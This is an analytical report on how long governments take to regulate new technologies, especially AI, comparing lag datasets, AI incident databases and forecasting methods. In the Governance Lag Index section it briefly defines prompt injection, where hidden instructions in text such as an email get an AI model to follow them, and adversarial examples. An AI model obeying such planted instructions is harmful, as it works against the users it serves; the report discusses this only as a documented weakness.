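The third case is high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares within fractions of a second. Gwern dated it to 1998 but noted that it was marginal until 2005. On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Thirty-five days later, the Securities and Exchange Commission published a rule that pauses trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moves 10% within five minutes. The lag to that rule is 12 years from 1998, five years from 2005, or five weeks from the crash. Gwern thought the rule did little about high-frequency trading itself and expected no serious American regulation for years, so the case is right-censored in the notes. The EU's rules took effect in January 2018, 20 years after Gwern's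 earliest date.

Gwern concluded that governments respond on the timescale of political cycles. Nevada's six-year lag fits that, but hacking and high-frequency trading each went without a law for several presidential terms. Gwern chose technologies that were already controversial, so the notes can't be used to estimate the lag for technologies that governments handled without controversy.

A reader replied with the case of aviation. The United States took 23 years, from the first flight in 1903 to the Air Commerce Act of 1926. The reader dated British regulation to 1920 and Soviet regulation to 1921, and suggested a lag of 17 to 23 years. That range measures the time to a comprehensive national law. Britain passed an act in June 1911 that let the government ban flights over particular places to protect the public, and Connecticut began licensing pilots the same year. The lag to those laws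 was about seven and a half years.

The reader also expected drone rules to take less than 20 years because the world now moves faster. Gwern answered that the delay for drones should be measured from their first major military use, or from when a civilian could first buy one cheaply and arm it, because the purpose was to learn how governments cope with new threats. Another reader objected that governments had regulated these technologies to extend their control, not because they felt threatened. American airlines and aircraft makers wanted the 1926 act, which gives the objection some support. The objection makes Gwern's estimates weaker evidence about how governments would react to an AI system they considered dangerous.

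### Two medians for China

The 2026 LessWrong study is closer to a proper dataset. It covers six AI milestones, including language models, self-driving cars and protein structure prediction, in China, the EU, the United States and Britain. T0 is when the milestone is announced, T2 is when the first binding rule takes effect, and observation ends on 31 December 2025.

The study reports a median total lag for China of 10.2 months in one part of the text and 31 months in another. For the EU it gives a range of 32.1 to 62.2 months. The United States and Britain have no median because most of their cases had no binding rule by the end of 2025.

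The 31-month figure comes from an analysis that merges related milestones. The EU's figures suggest how the merging works. The table shows the lags for three of OpenAI's language models, with GPT-3's measured from the date of its paper, 28 May 2020.

| Model | T0 | Months to China's generative AI rules (15 Aug 2023) | Months to the EU's general-purpose duties (2 Aug 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
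| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | 38.6 | 62.2 |
| ChatGPT | 30 Nov 2022 | 8.5 | 32.1 |
| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | 5.1 | 28.6 |

The two ends of the EU's range match the lags for ChatGPT and GPT-3 to one decimal place. The median lag is 32.1 months if the three models count separately, but counting them as one technology that first appeared with GPT-3 leaves only the 62.2-month lag. Merging them would also lengthen China's median, because it removes the two short lags for ChatGPT and GPT-4.

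China's 31-month lag for GPT-3 fits this explanation if the study measured it up to the January 2023 rules on synthetic media. But those rules also covered chatbots, so measuring ChatGPT's lag the same way would give 41 days, rather than the study's 258.

The shorter median is closer to how long a new product goes without a rule, and the longer one is closer to how long a new kind of technology does. The study calls the EU's 62 months the top of a range in one passage and a lower bound in another. "Lower bound" is the safer description, since the unfinished cases could still raise the median.

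The study puts China's draft rules at about day 170 after ChatGPT's release rather than day 132, perhaps because it counted to the end of the public consultation on 10 May 2023 (day 161).

The study's main conclusion, that most of the lag is in the response, depends partly on the choice of T1, the date of recognition. If the EU's recognition of ChatGPT were dated to some point after the release instead of to the Commission's 2021 proposal, its response lag would be more than a third shorter.

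The results for other milestones rest on one case per government. For self-driving cars, China had a binding rule after nine and a half months and the United States after 24 months. Five years after Google DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, the best-known AI system for predicting protein structures, none of the four governments had a binding rule aimed at such systems.

The study also finds that AI's lags are short by historical standards. It gives 23 years for aviation, 58 for the telephone (from the first patent to the creation of the Federal Communications Commission) and four for nuclear power. But no lag in a study that runs from 2017 to 2025 can be longer than nine years, so AI's would look shorter than aviation's even if governments had not sped up. The study also measures AI's lag to the first binding rule, but the telephone's to the founding of a dedicated agency. Congress had already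 put telephone companies under an existing commission in 1910, 34 years after the patent, which is a closer match for a first binding rule.

### From a published weakness to enforcement

The Governance Lag Index starts from weaknesses in AI systems instead of new capabilities. Wedd (2026), in *Quantifying the Governance Lag*, proposed it as part of Failure-First, a project on how AI systems fail, especially those that control robots. The index uses four dates:

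- documentation, when someone first publishes evidence of the weakness;
- framework, when a non-binding guideline first addresses it;
- enactment, when a legislature passes a law that covers it;
- enforcement, when an authority can fine someone or halt the system's use.

The formula adds up the three intervals between them:

GLI = (framework − documentation) + (enactment − framework) + (enforcement − enactment)

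The two middle dates cancel, so the index is the enforcement date minus the documentation date. It is close to a total lag, with T0 set at the first published evidence of a problem. Wedd points out that companies often find a weakness months before anyone publishes it, so the index understates how long the weakness has existed.

The first version of Failure-First's dataset has ten events and sorts responses into four stages: a published framework, a law, enforcement, and evidence that enforcement reduced the problem. Its longest lag is 3,362 days, for adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a model misidentify what they show. The lag runs from December 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues described them, to the release of a NIST guide to attacks on machine learning.

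The 3,362 days end at a draft of that guide. NIST (2023) lists drafts dated 30 October 2019 and 8 March 2023 and a final text dated 4 January 2024, and only the March 2023 draft matches the count. Counting to the 2019 draft would make the lag 2,137 days, while counting to the final text, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), would make it 3,664 days, a difference of more than four years. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, uses the final date.

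Whichever text is used, the figure is a recognition lag, because NIST's guide is voluntary. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to guard against adversarial examples where appropriate. That requirement is due to apply in December 2027, 14 years after Szegedy's paper.

The index is also inconsistent about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text, such as an email, that an AI model then reads and follows. Researchers first documented it in September 2022. The ten-event version gives 1,421 days to the first framework. Failure-First's later version, with 90 events, gives 136 days because it counts the risk management framework that NIST published in January 2023. A third version, with 133 entries, describes the same 1,421 days as the time to "pending enforcement", and Failure-First calls this the only fully computable case. Wedd, however, treats the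 lag as open-ended.

The dates support the 136 days for the framework. Counting 1,421 days from mid-September 2022 gives the start of August 2026, when the AI Act's high-risk duties were then due to apply. The EU has since postponed those duties by 16 months, so the interval would now be about 1,908 days, which is still a forecast. The ten-event version also uses NIST's January 2023 framework as the end date for a related weakness, in which a model puts a user's instructions above its developer's. That entry has a lag of −449 days, because the framework came out before the April 2024 paper that supplies the start date. If the framework was specific enough to end that lag, it should also have ended the lag for prompt injection.

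Failure-First warns that ten events are too few for averages or trends, which would need at least 30 events with complete dates. The 90-event version reports averages, but only nine of its events have reached enforcement. The median lag for those nine is 2,032 days, or about five and a half years, and the mean is 1,825 days. The other 81 have not yet reached enforcement (they are right-censored), so the median for all 90 is probably longer, if enough of them ever reach enforcement for a median to exist.

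The nine finished cases also differ widely in length and in the kinds of events they start and end with. The longest runs 3,008 days, from a 2016 published analysis that found racial bias in COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict reoffending, to new powers in 2024. The shortest runs 65 days, from a near miss between a driverless Waymo car and a school bus to a recall under the American road safety regulator's existing powers.

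The later 133-entry version still contains dating errors. It lists the AI Act's bans on practices such as social scoring as becoming enforceable on 2 February 2026 and calls this the first binding AI enforcement milestone in history. The bans took effect a year earlier, and China's rules for generative AI had been in force since August 2023.

### Comparing AI with aircraft and reactors

Failure-First concludes that the lag is longer for AI than for other dangerous industries. The 90-event version compares AI's five and a half years with one to three years for a new type of aircraft, two to four for a new reactor design and three to seven for a new class of drug. The figures for the other industries measure how long a manufacturer waits for approval, which is regulatory delay, so they can't show that aviation regulators respond to new dangers faster.

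Wedd's own comparison is better because it does measure responses to failures. It gives about four and a half months from the first fatal crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in October 2018 to the worldwide grounding, and about four months for the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. It gives seven years for the painkiller Vioxx and almost seven for the financial rules that followed the collapse of Lehman Brothers.

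The aviation and nuclear cases start from a disaster, whereas most of the AI cases start from a research paper. A paper that demonstrates a weakness under laboratory conditions gives a regulator much less reason to act than a crash that kills everyone on board. The Waymo recall is more like the aviation and nuclear cases, since it also began with an incident involving a product that a regulator already supervised, and it took half as long as grounding the 737 MAX. This suggests that much of the apparent difference between the industries comes from the choice of start date, although one recall doesn't show that AI regulators are quick.

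Liu proposes similar measures for robots and wants to test them first through pilot studies in particular industries. Such a test might have caught some of the index's inconsistencies.

### What counts of laws measure

Much larger datasets exist for AI laws. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, counts 11 AI laws passed by G20 countries in 2025, along with 150 passed by American states and 58 federal regulations. According to the previous edition, the states passed 49 in 2023 and 131 in 2024.

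These counts alone can't show whether governments have become faster. Suppose each new technology gets one law, always the same number of years after it appears. If the number of new technologies grows by 30% a year, so does the number of laws, whether the lag is one year or ten.

The counting method also affects the totals. According to Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026), software searches legislatures' websites for terms such as "machine learning", and AI analysis and human checks follow. Each law counts once, so a broad statute such as South Korea's framework act adds no more than a narrow one. The state tally includes only laws whose final text contains the words "artificial intelligence", so it misses laws that regulate the same software under another name. Stanford HAI changed its method for national laws in 2026 and limited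 the count to the G20, so the new totals are hard to compare with those in earlier editions.

A higher count of AI laws and regulations doesn't mean more restrictions. The state laws that Stanford HAI highlights include Montana's Right to Compute Act, which limits the state's power to restrict AI, and the federal regulations it highlights include an export rule that the Trump administration rescinded within months. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2025) reports 59 federal regulations in 2024. The total was almost the same a year later, although the government had switched from adding requirements for AI developers to removing them.

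The LessWrong study uses these counts to compare the growth of AI and its regulation. The share of American businesses using AI rose 8.4-fold, from 5.2% in January 2023 to 43.8% in September 2025, while the annual number of federal AI regulations rose 2.4-fold. The study concludes that adoption grew about 3.5 times as fast. But the regulation figure stops in 2024. A regulator that wrote one good rule in 2023 and needed no more would also do badly by this measure.

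AGORA, the Georgetown archive of AI laws and policies, is more promising because it stores the documents themselves. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, used 684 of its American federal documents, both proposed and enacted, to see which industries get the most attention. They compared this with a survey in which 272 experts rated each industry's vulnerability to 24 AI risks from 1 to 5. For each risk, the gap is

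(vulnerability − 1) / 4 − share of the documents on that risk that mention the industry

If experts rate an industry at 3 and a fifth of the documents mention it, the gap is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Finance and health care had less coverage than expected from their ratings, and public administration and national security had more. Hung and colleagues caution that the way the score is calculated makes most gaps positive, and that it ranks industries without measuring how much regulation is missing. The score also doesn't measure time, so an industry with a gap of 0.3 could have waited one year or twenty.

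A researcher could take T1 and T2 from AGORA's documents and T0 from another source. But AGORA mostly leaves out general laws, so a dataset that took its laws only from AGORA would overstate some lags. For example, it would miss the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which already made AI-run computer break-ins a crime.

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examines in more detail how long people wait for AI products, by comparing when models became available in different places. For example, Claude 3 Opus reached Anthropic's web app in the EU 71 days late, at a time when it was the highest-ranked model. Companies may hold back a release because they are unsure how data protection law applies. This is closer to regulatory delay than to lag, although no law required them to wait for permission.

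### Which figures can be compared

| Attempt | Clock starts | Clock stops | Cases | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gwern's notes, 2013 | Technology becomes feasible | First law or rule that reacts to it | 3 technologies | 6 years to about 20, with one unfinished |
| Reply on aviation | First flight | Comprehensive national law | 3 countries | 17 to 23 years |
| LessWrong study, 2026 | AI milestone announced | Binding rule in force | 6 milestones, 4 governments | China 10.2 or 31 months, EU 32.1 to 62.2, no median for the US or Britain |
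| Failure-First, 10 events | Weakness published | Usually a non-binding framework | 10 weaknesses | Longest 3,362 days, no average |
| Failure-First, 90 events | Weakness published or incident | An authority can enforce a rule | 9 finished, 81 unfinished | Median of finished cases 2,032 days |
| Stanford HAI, 2026 | None | Law or regulation issued | 11 G20 laws, 150 state laws and 58 US federal regulations in 2025 | No lag |
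| Hung and colleagues | None | Document proposed or enacted | 684 US federal documents | No lag |

The soundest comparison is between China and the EU in the LessWrong study, because both lags start from the same release and end when a binding rule takes effect. China's rules for generative AI took effect 718 days before the EU's duties for general-purpose models. The difference is the same whether the lags are measured from the release of ChatGPT or GPT-4, so the two models provide only one comparison. A single comparison is weak evidence of how quickly the two governments would respond to a different technology.

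The aviation figures in the reply to Gwern and in the LessWrong study agree because both come from subtracting 1903 from 1926, so they count as one piece of evidence. Neither can be compared with Failure-First's median for AI, which is counted from published weaknesses and excludes unfinished cases.

Three of the attempts cover self-driving cars. Gwern's estimate of the lag is about six years, the LessWrong study's is two years for the United States, and the median of Failure-First's four finished cases is 5.8 years. Gwern's and Failure-First's figures are close only by coincidence, because Gwern measures from a desert race to Nevada's law, while Failure-First combines fatal crashes, attacks on sensors and the Waymo recall. The LessWrong study starts from a milestone in 2017 or later, when Nevada's law was already at least five years old, so its lag would be negative if state laws counted.

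## What can incident databases add?

Researchers have mostly measured regulatory lag from a product launch or a research paper, because both have clear dates. An incident database, which records cases in which a technology harmed someone or nearly did, offers another possible start date: the first known harm. It can also show when harms became frequent enough for officials to notice, and whether they became rarer after a rule took effect. AI incident databases are fairly useful for dating a first harm but poor for testing whether a rule worked.

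### How three databases find and date incidents

The AI Incident Database (AIID) has been public since 2020. Contributors submit news articles, court filings and other documents, and editors group documents about the same event into one incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Near misses count if something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, a robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power is a near miss, but one that detects the fault and shuts itself down usually isn't.

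AIID editors should date an incident to the harmful event or, for a continuing problem, to the first harm. If they can't establish either, they may use the date of a lawsuit or investigation, then the date of the first public report, and as a last resort the publication date of their main source. A paper showing that a model is vulnerable to attack doesn't qualify as an incident, so the AIID usually has no date for a capability that hasn't yet harmed anyone.

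The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, uses software to compile its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then classify each AI-related event as an incident, a hazard (which could plausibly have led to harm) or neither. AIM adds articles to an event for only four days, so a lawsuit a year later may appear as a new incident, whereas an AIID editor would attach it to the original one.

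People also select the entries in the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository. Its scope is broader and includes job losses, environmental damage and misleading marketing, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025). The sizes of the AIID and AIM come from *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026).

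| Database | Who selects the incidents | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIID | Editors, from submitted documents | 1,460 incidents in spring 2026 |
| AIM | Language models, from news | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in spring 2026 |
| AIAAIC | Editors, from public sources | 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024 |

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) merged the three databases in September 2026 and found 9,001 separate incidents since 2016. It studied 1,901 of these in detail, but only 1,036 had a recorded date for the start of the harm. For the other 45%, it used the date under which the database listed the incident. A lag measured from that date may be too short, because the harm may have started earlier.

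### When did deepfakes become a visible problem?

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 296 AIID incidents involving deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). The series starts in March 2017, but nobody could have used that date at the time because deepfake incidents from before 2019 often took years to come to light.

The study also looked for when deepfake incidents rose clearly above their earlier level. It adjusted the counts for press attention, using Google searches for "deepfake", and for the availability of tools, using the number of people who had starred eight deepfake programs on the software site GitHub. A program for detecting sudden changes then dated the rise to March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. On a more sensitive setting, it found the clearest jump in January 2023. Abraham and colleagues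 link the March 2022 date to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but both came out in 2023, which favours the later date.

The EU's duty to label synthetic images, audio and video has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. The lag to that date is nine years and five months from the start of the series, four years and five months from March 2022, and three years and seven months from January 2023. The two later starting dates are better for judging how quickly officials reacted to a growing problem, but they depend on the settings of a statistical program.

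The database is much less useful for testing whether a response worked. Abraham and colleagues report that deepfake risk fell significantly after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020. But the AIID has only two to four deepfake incidents a year from around that time, and their monthly average rose from 0.2 before July 2020 to 0.3 afterwards. The fall appears only after the adjustments for press attention and tools.

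### Records that don't depend on the press

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues used these reports to check the AI Incident Database (AIID). From January 2019 to February 2025, the AIID recorded at most four self-driving incidents a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions a month to the state. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together and 0 that they were unrelated. Allowing for a two-month delay in press coverage raised it to only 0.2. Part of the mismatch arises because the AIID figures include some incidents outside California and incidents involving Tesla cars that a human driver was supervising.

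In October 2023 California suspended the permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. Cruise stopped operating, and its collisions, which had been running at six to eight a month, fell to almost none. The AIID series rose slightly over the same period because the story attracted heavy coverage. A researcher with only the AIID might have concluded that the suspension had no effect or made things worse. The drop in the state's collision data reflects Cruise taking its cars off the road and isn't evidence that the cars became safer.

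The CVE list gives each publicly known software flaw an identifier. The year in the identifier is when someone reserved the number or published the flaw, which may be long before or after the first attack. The list also grows when more people, or AI models, search for flaws, even if software is no less secure. CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, which began in November 2021, is closer to a record of harm because CISA requires reliable evidence that attackers have used a flaw before listing it. But the catalogue gives the date CISA added each flaw, which is better evidence for T1, the recognition date, than for the date of first harm.

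The FAA's drone-sighting reports, which come from pilots, air traffic controllers, police and the public, worked well as a warning but are a weaker measure of danger. In August 2015 the agency announced that pilots had reported more than 650 drones so far that year, compared with 238 in all of 2014. Two months later the government announced that hobbyists would have to register. The Academy of Model Aeronautics, which represents hobbyists and so had an interest in the result, reviewed 764 sightings that year and counted only 27 that the reports described as near misses. People also report more sightings when drones are in the news. During a scare over drones in New Jersey in late 2024, the FBI received more than 5,000 tips within weeks, but they produced only about 100 leads.

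### Why incident counts mislead

Contributors to the AIID submit almost entirely English-language media reports, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) examined AIAAIC data in which 46.9% of incidents were in the United States and 5.9% in China. If the first harm in China enters a database late or never, China's lag will look too short in comparisons with other countries.

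*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much the English-language databases miss. It groups 264,776 English and Chinese news reports into 54,386 incidents, with about two thirds of the reports coming from Chinese sources. The AIID has about 3% as many incidents, but the two counts aren't directly comparable because RiskNet also includes potential harms and its software splits some incidents into several. In a test on 351 known incidents, the software produced 476 groups. If it did the same throughout, the true total would be about 40,000. Most of the Chinese reports came from a commercial collection of negative news about AI, so the proportions don't show which country has more incidents.

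Some harms never make the news in any language. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that subtle persuasion and growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce anything to report. A database would date such a harm to the first death or lawsuit, possibly years after it began.

Duplicates can make a small increase look like a surge. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found eight matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Four cases over two years are far too few to show a surge, but a researcher who used the raw matches to date the signal would have found one in 2025.

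The databases' methods also change. The OECD replaced AIM's older classification software with language models in November 2024 and has been reclassifying earlier entries, so a jump in AIM's counts around that date may come from the new software. By 2022, the AIID had a backlog of risks that didn't fit its definition of an incident. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced separate categories for risks that had not yet caused harm and for repeats of known incidents. The AIID's editors also keep adding old cases, so its count for 2020 depends on the download date. Researchers measuring lag should keep a dated copy of the database they use.

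Press attention can raise or lower incident counts. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that growing interest in AI leads people to report more incidents, while routine failures attract less coverage as the technology becomes familiar. It describes the second effect as probably much stronger, but does not measure either.

Even a complete count of incidents would need to be compared with how much the technology is used. Since 2021 the American road safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 such crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from about 9.4 crashes per million miles to 5.4 even though the number of crashes nearly doubled.

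The mileage for 2025 is uncertain because it is based on figures from Waymo, the largest operator, and the average of two estimates of Waymo's share of total mileage, 49% and 68%. The 2025 rate fell whichever share is used, to about 4.4 or 7.5. But in June 2025 the regulator stopped requiring reports of minor crashes with less than $1,000 of damage, which may account for some of the fall.

### Correcting for late reports

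A database undercounts recent incidents because some reports have yet to arrive. Epidemiologists correct for this with a method called nowcasting, which in its simplest form is one division:

estimated total = incidents on file ÷ share usually on file by this point

Suppose a database usually has 40% of a quarter's incidents within three months, and it now has 100 for the last quarter. The estimated total is 100 ÷ 0.4 = 250. The 40% comes from older quarters, for which nearly all reports have arrived. The table adds two earlier quarters to this invented example.

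| Quarter | On file now | Share usually on file by now | Estimated total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two before the last | 225 | 90% | 250 |
| One before the last | 150 | 60% | 250 |
| Last | 100 | 40% | 250 |

The number of incidents on file falls by more than half, although the number that occurred stays the same. If a rule had taken effect after the first of these quarters, a researcher using the uncorrected counts would wrongly credit it with reducing incidents.

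The correction also magnifies errors. Each extra record in the last quarter adds 2.5 to the estimate. The estimate should be 333 if the true share is 30%, and 200 if it is 50%.

Reporting delays vary a lot by subject. Abraham and colleagues found that reports of self-driving incidents appeared 170 days after the event on average. The curve they fitted implies a median of about 17 days, so a few very late reports account for most of the average. For deepfakes since 2021, the median was one day, and 97.7% of incidents had a report within four months. These figures probably understate the full delay. The study excluded reports that appeared more than five years after the event. It also measured only the time until a report appeared, and *Scheming in the wild* (2026) notes that databases can take months to add one.

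The correction fails when the delay changes. For deepfakes, the delay shrank from years to a day within a short period. If the database in the example began recording 80% of incidents within three months, 100 records would mean 125 incidents, and using the old share would give an estimate twice as high. A new reporting duty is likely to change the delay just when a researcher wants to compare harm before and after the duty took effect.

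The method also cannot recover incidents that nobody reports. If only one incident in ten ever reaches the database, the 250 in the example represent 2,500 actual incidents. The estimate for a quarter with no incidents on file is always zero, whatever the usual delay.

### What the new reporting duties will make measurable

Companies rarely report AI incidents unless they have to. Allmendinger and colleagues found that the companies responsible for the 1,901 incidents had reported fewer than 2% of them in their filings to the American securities regulator. These filings must cover risks that matter to investors.

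The EU and a few American states now require some reports about AI itself:

- In the EU, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office since August 2025. The AI Act also requires reports on high-risk systems, within 2 to 15 days, but few are likely before its main rules for those systems apply, in December 2027 or later.
- California has required developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, generally within 15 days.
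- New York's duty begins in January 2027, and Illinois has also enacted a law that covers incident reporting.

Mengesha and colleagues point out that the California and New York laws apply to only a handful of developers and cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model.

These reports should let officials calculate how long they took to learn of an incident and how long they then took to act. Outsiders mostly won't be able to, because the EU has no general duty to publish the reports, and California plans only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027, which will probably leave out the dates of individual cases.

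It will also be hard to tell whether the laws reduce harm. California's safety and reporting duties began on the same day, so there are no mandatory reports from before the law to compare with. Serious incidents are rare. If a state averaged two a year, it would still have none in about 14% of years by chance, so one year without a serious incident after a new rule would be weak evidence that the rule had worked.

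California's rule for self-driving cars avoids much of this difficulty because it covers minor collisions as well as serious ones and requires companies to disclose their mileage. A similar rule for chatbots would have to require reports of less serious failures and a count of the conversations in which failures could have occurred.

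## Can the next lag be forecast?

Forecasters can estimate the remaining wait fairly well once an agency has almost finished a rule, but poorly before a legislature has agreed to write one. The best-supported predictor of a fast response is an agency's power to give immediate orders to companies it already supervises. Disasters, public attention and published guidelines probably matter too, but there is less evidence for them.

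### What makes governments act quickly?

Italy restricted ChatGPT within four months by using a data-protection law it already had. According to the LessWrong study, reuse of existing law is the most consistent predictor of a short lag. But a general power to write rules isn't enough. OSHA had that power throughout the three decades in which its workplace standards took almost eight years on average. TSA's pipeline directive and CISA's repair deadlines came quickly because both agencies could issue an order without first publishing a draft. A forecaster therefore needs to know how soon an agency could bind a company, as well as whether it has authority over the subject.

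Agencies sometimes leave such powers unused. On 18 March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and the state's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days later. The federal road safety regulator needed no new law to order companies to report such crashes, but it did not do so until June 2021, more than three years after the death.

Disasters can push an agency to act, but sometimes it takes a second one. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual, because a faulty sensor could make the aircraft push its own nose down. That December the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10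 March 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, the EU on 12 March, and the United States on 13 March.

The FAA issued a binding order on the flight manual nine days after the first crash. It grounded the aircraft 135 days after the first crash, and only three days after the second. Congress changed the law on how the FAA certifies aircraft in December 2020, almost 26 months after the first crash. Someone who knew in November 2018 about the crash and the FAA's emergency powers would probably have predicted a response within weeks, which was right for the flight manual order but not for the grounding.

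The trading pauses introduced 35 days after the US stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 were also only a first response. The SEC (2010), the American securities regulator, approved them as a six-month pilot. The exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, had proposed the rules, which probably saved time. At first the pauses covered only S&P 500 stocks and left out exchange-traded funds, which made up the largest part of the nearly 21,000 trades cancelled after the crash. According to PLANSPONSOR's *SEC Approves, Extends New Circuit Breakers* (2010), the SEC had extended the pauses to more stocks and some of these funds by 10 September, 127 days after the crash.

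The pilot's replacement took much longer. White & Case's *SEC Approves New Exchange Rules Addressing Extraordinary Stock and Market Volatility* (2012) dates its approval to 31 May 2012, 756 days after the crash. The new mechanism prevents trades outside a set price band (ThinkAdvisor, *SEC Approves Rules Related to ‘Flash Crash’*, 2012), whereas the pilot paused trading after the price had moved.

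People remember these two cases partly because the first responses were quick, so the cases are poor evidence of how often a disaster brings a quick response. By Wedd's count, the responses to the painkiller Vioxx and to the collapse of Lehman Brothers each took about seven years.

The evidence on public attention comes mainly from the LessWrong study, which combined news coverage, Google searches and a hand-made list of regulatory events from 2015 to 2025. AI regulatory events rose from 0.15 per month before ChatGPT's release to 1.00 per month afterwards, or from about 14 events in total to 37 if the list covers the whole period. The most active period for regulation also had the most positive sustained press coverage, which does not fit well with the view that alarming news drives regulation.

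The study's tests could not establish whether attention leads to regulation or whether attention, regulation and new capabilities rise together. Once the study accounted for search interest, the volume of news coverage didn't help predict regulation. Some of the later events belonged to processes, such as the EU's AI Act, that started before ChatGPT. As with counts of laws, more events a month don't necessarily mean shorter lags.

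The best evidence on guidelines comes from medical devices. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first device of a new kind spent 34%, or 7.2 months, longer in the American approval process than later entrants. This implies approval times of about 28 months for pioneers and 21 months for later devices. The early version of the paper compared each pioneer with the first company to follow it, using approvals from 1977 to 2007.

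Stern found that approval times were meaningfully shorter once the regulator had published objective guidelines on what it wanted to see, but had little to do with technological novelty. This suggests that the pioneers' longer wait isn't due to regulators needing more time to understand new technology. Inexperienced applicants probably don't explain it either. Smith School of Business' *counting the costs and opportunities of medical tech regulation* reports that the share of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers.

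Regulators may publish guidelines first for the devices they find easiest to assess, so the guidelines might not cause all of the difference. Stern measured regulatory delay rather than regulatory lag, so the 7.2 months can't go into a forecast of lag. The idea that an agency works faster when it already has a template may still apply. If so, a second law on AI chatbots should take less time than the first, even if the chatbots have changed a lot.

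### Base rates and hazard models

A base-rate forecast starts from what happened in similar cases. The forecaster defines the response, lists comparable technologies and estimates their survival curve, S(t). If a technology has already waited *t* months, the chance of a response within the next *s* months is

1 − S(t + s) / S(t)

In the ten invented cases used earlier, 70% still had no rule after 12 months and 47% had none after 36. A technology that still has no rule after a year therefore has about a one in three chance of getting one in the next two years.

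This method needs little data, but the forecast depends heavily on which past cases count as similar. For computer attacks, orders under existing powers took between three weeks and eight months, while legislation took between three and almost 20 years. A forecaster who groups an AI safety bill with the orders will predict a delay that is years too short.

When there are no similar cases, Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough starting point. If something has not happened in *n* years, the chance that it happens next year is 1 / (n + 2). Congress passed no law on frontier AI in the four years after ChatGPT's release, so the rule gives one chance in six, or about 17%. The rule treats every year alike and does not account for the bills already in Congress, so most people would want to adjust the estimate.

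A hazard model starts from the hazard rate instead. For the ten invented cases, this was a constant 0.0172 a month, which gives a 19% chance of a response within a year. With only six completed responses, the 95% range is about 7% to 36%. Unlike a simple base rate, a hazard model can include predictors, usually by multiplying the hazard by a fixed factor for each one. If emergency powers tripled the rate, for example, the chance of a response within a year would rise from 19% to 46%.

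Estimating those factors takes far more data than anyone has collected on AI. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten completed responses per predictor, so a model with four predictors (emergency powers, disasters, attention and guidelines) would need about 40, more than all the cases in the LessWrong study. The factors may also change with the political calendar. A bill's chance of passing falls towards zero as a Congress ends, then resets when the next one meets.

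### Adding up the remaining stages

If officials are already writing a rule, a forecaster can list the remaining steps, use past rules to estimate how long each will take, and add up the estimates. CISA's incident-reporting rule, which went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, is an example.

The White House review of CISA's rule should take at most 90 days, so it should end by 30 December. A major rule normally can't take effect until 60 days after publication, so the earliest likely effective date is about the end of February 2027. But by 8 December the White House had already spent 151 days reviewing the FAA's drone rule, and a review of that length would delay CISA's rule until the end of April. Either date is nearly six years after the Colonial Pipeline attack.

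The method works much less well early on. Forecasters can add the average durations of the stages, but they have to multiply the chances of finishing each one on time. If four independent stages each have an 80% chance of finishing on schedule, the chance that all four do is only 41%. Stages can also repeat, as when the FAA reopened comments on its drone rule. The past durations usually come from finished rules, which leaves out the slowest ones.

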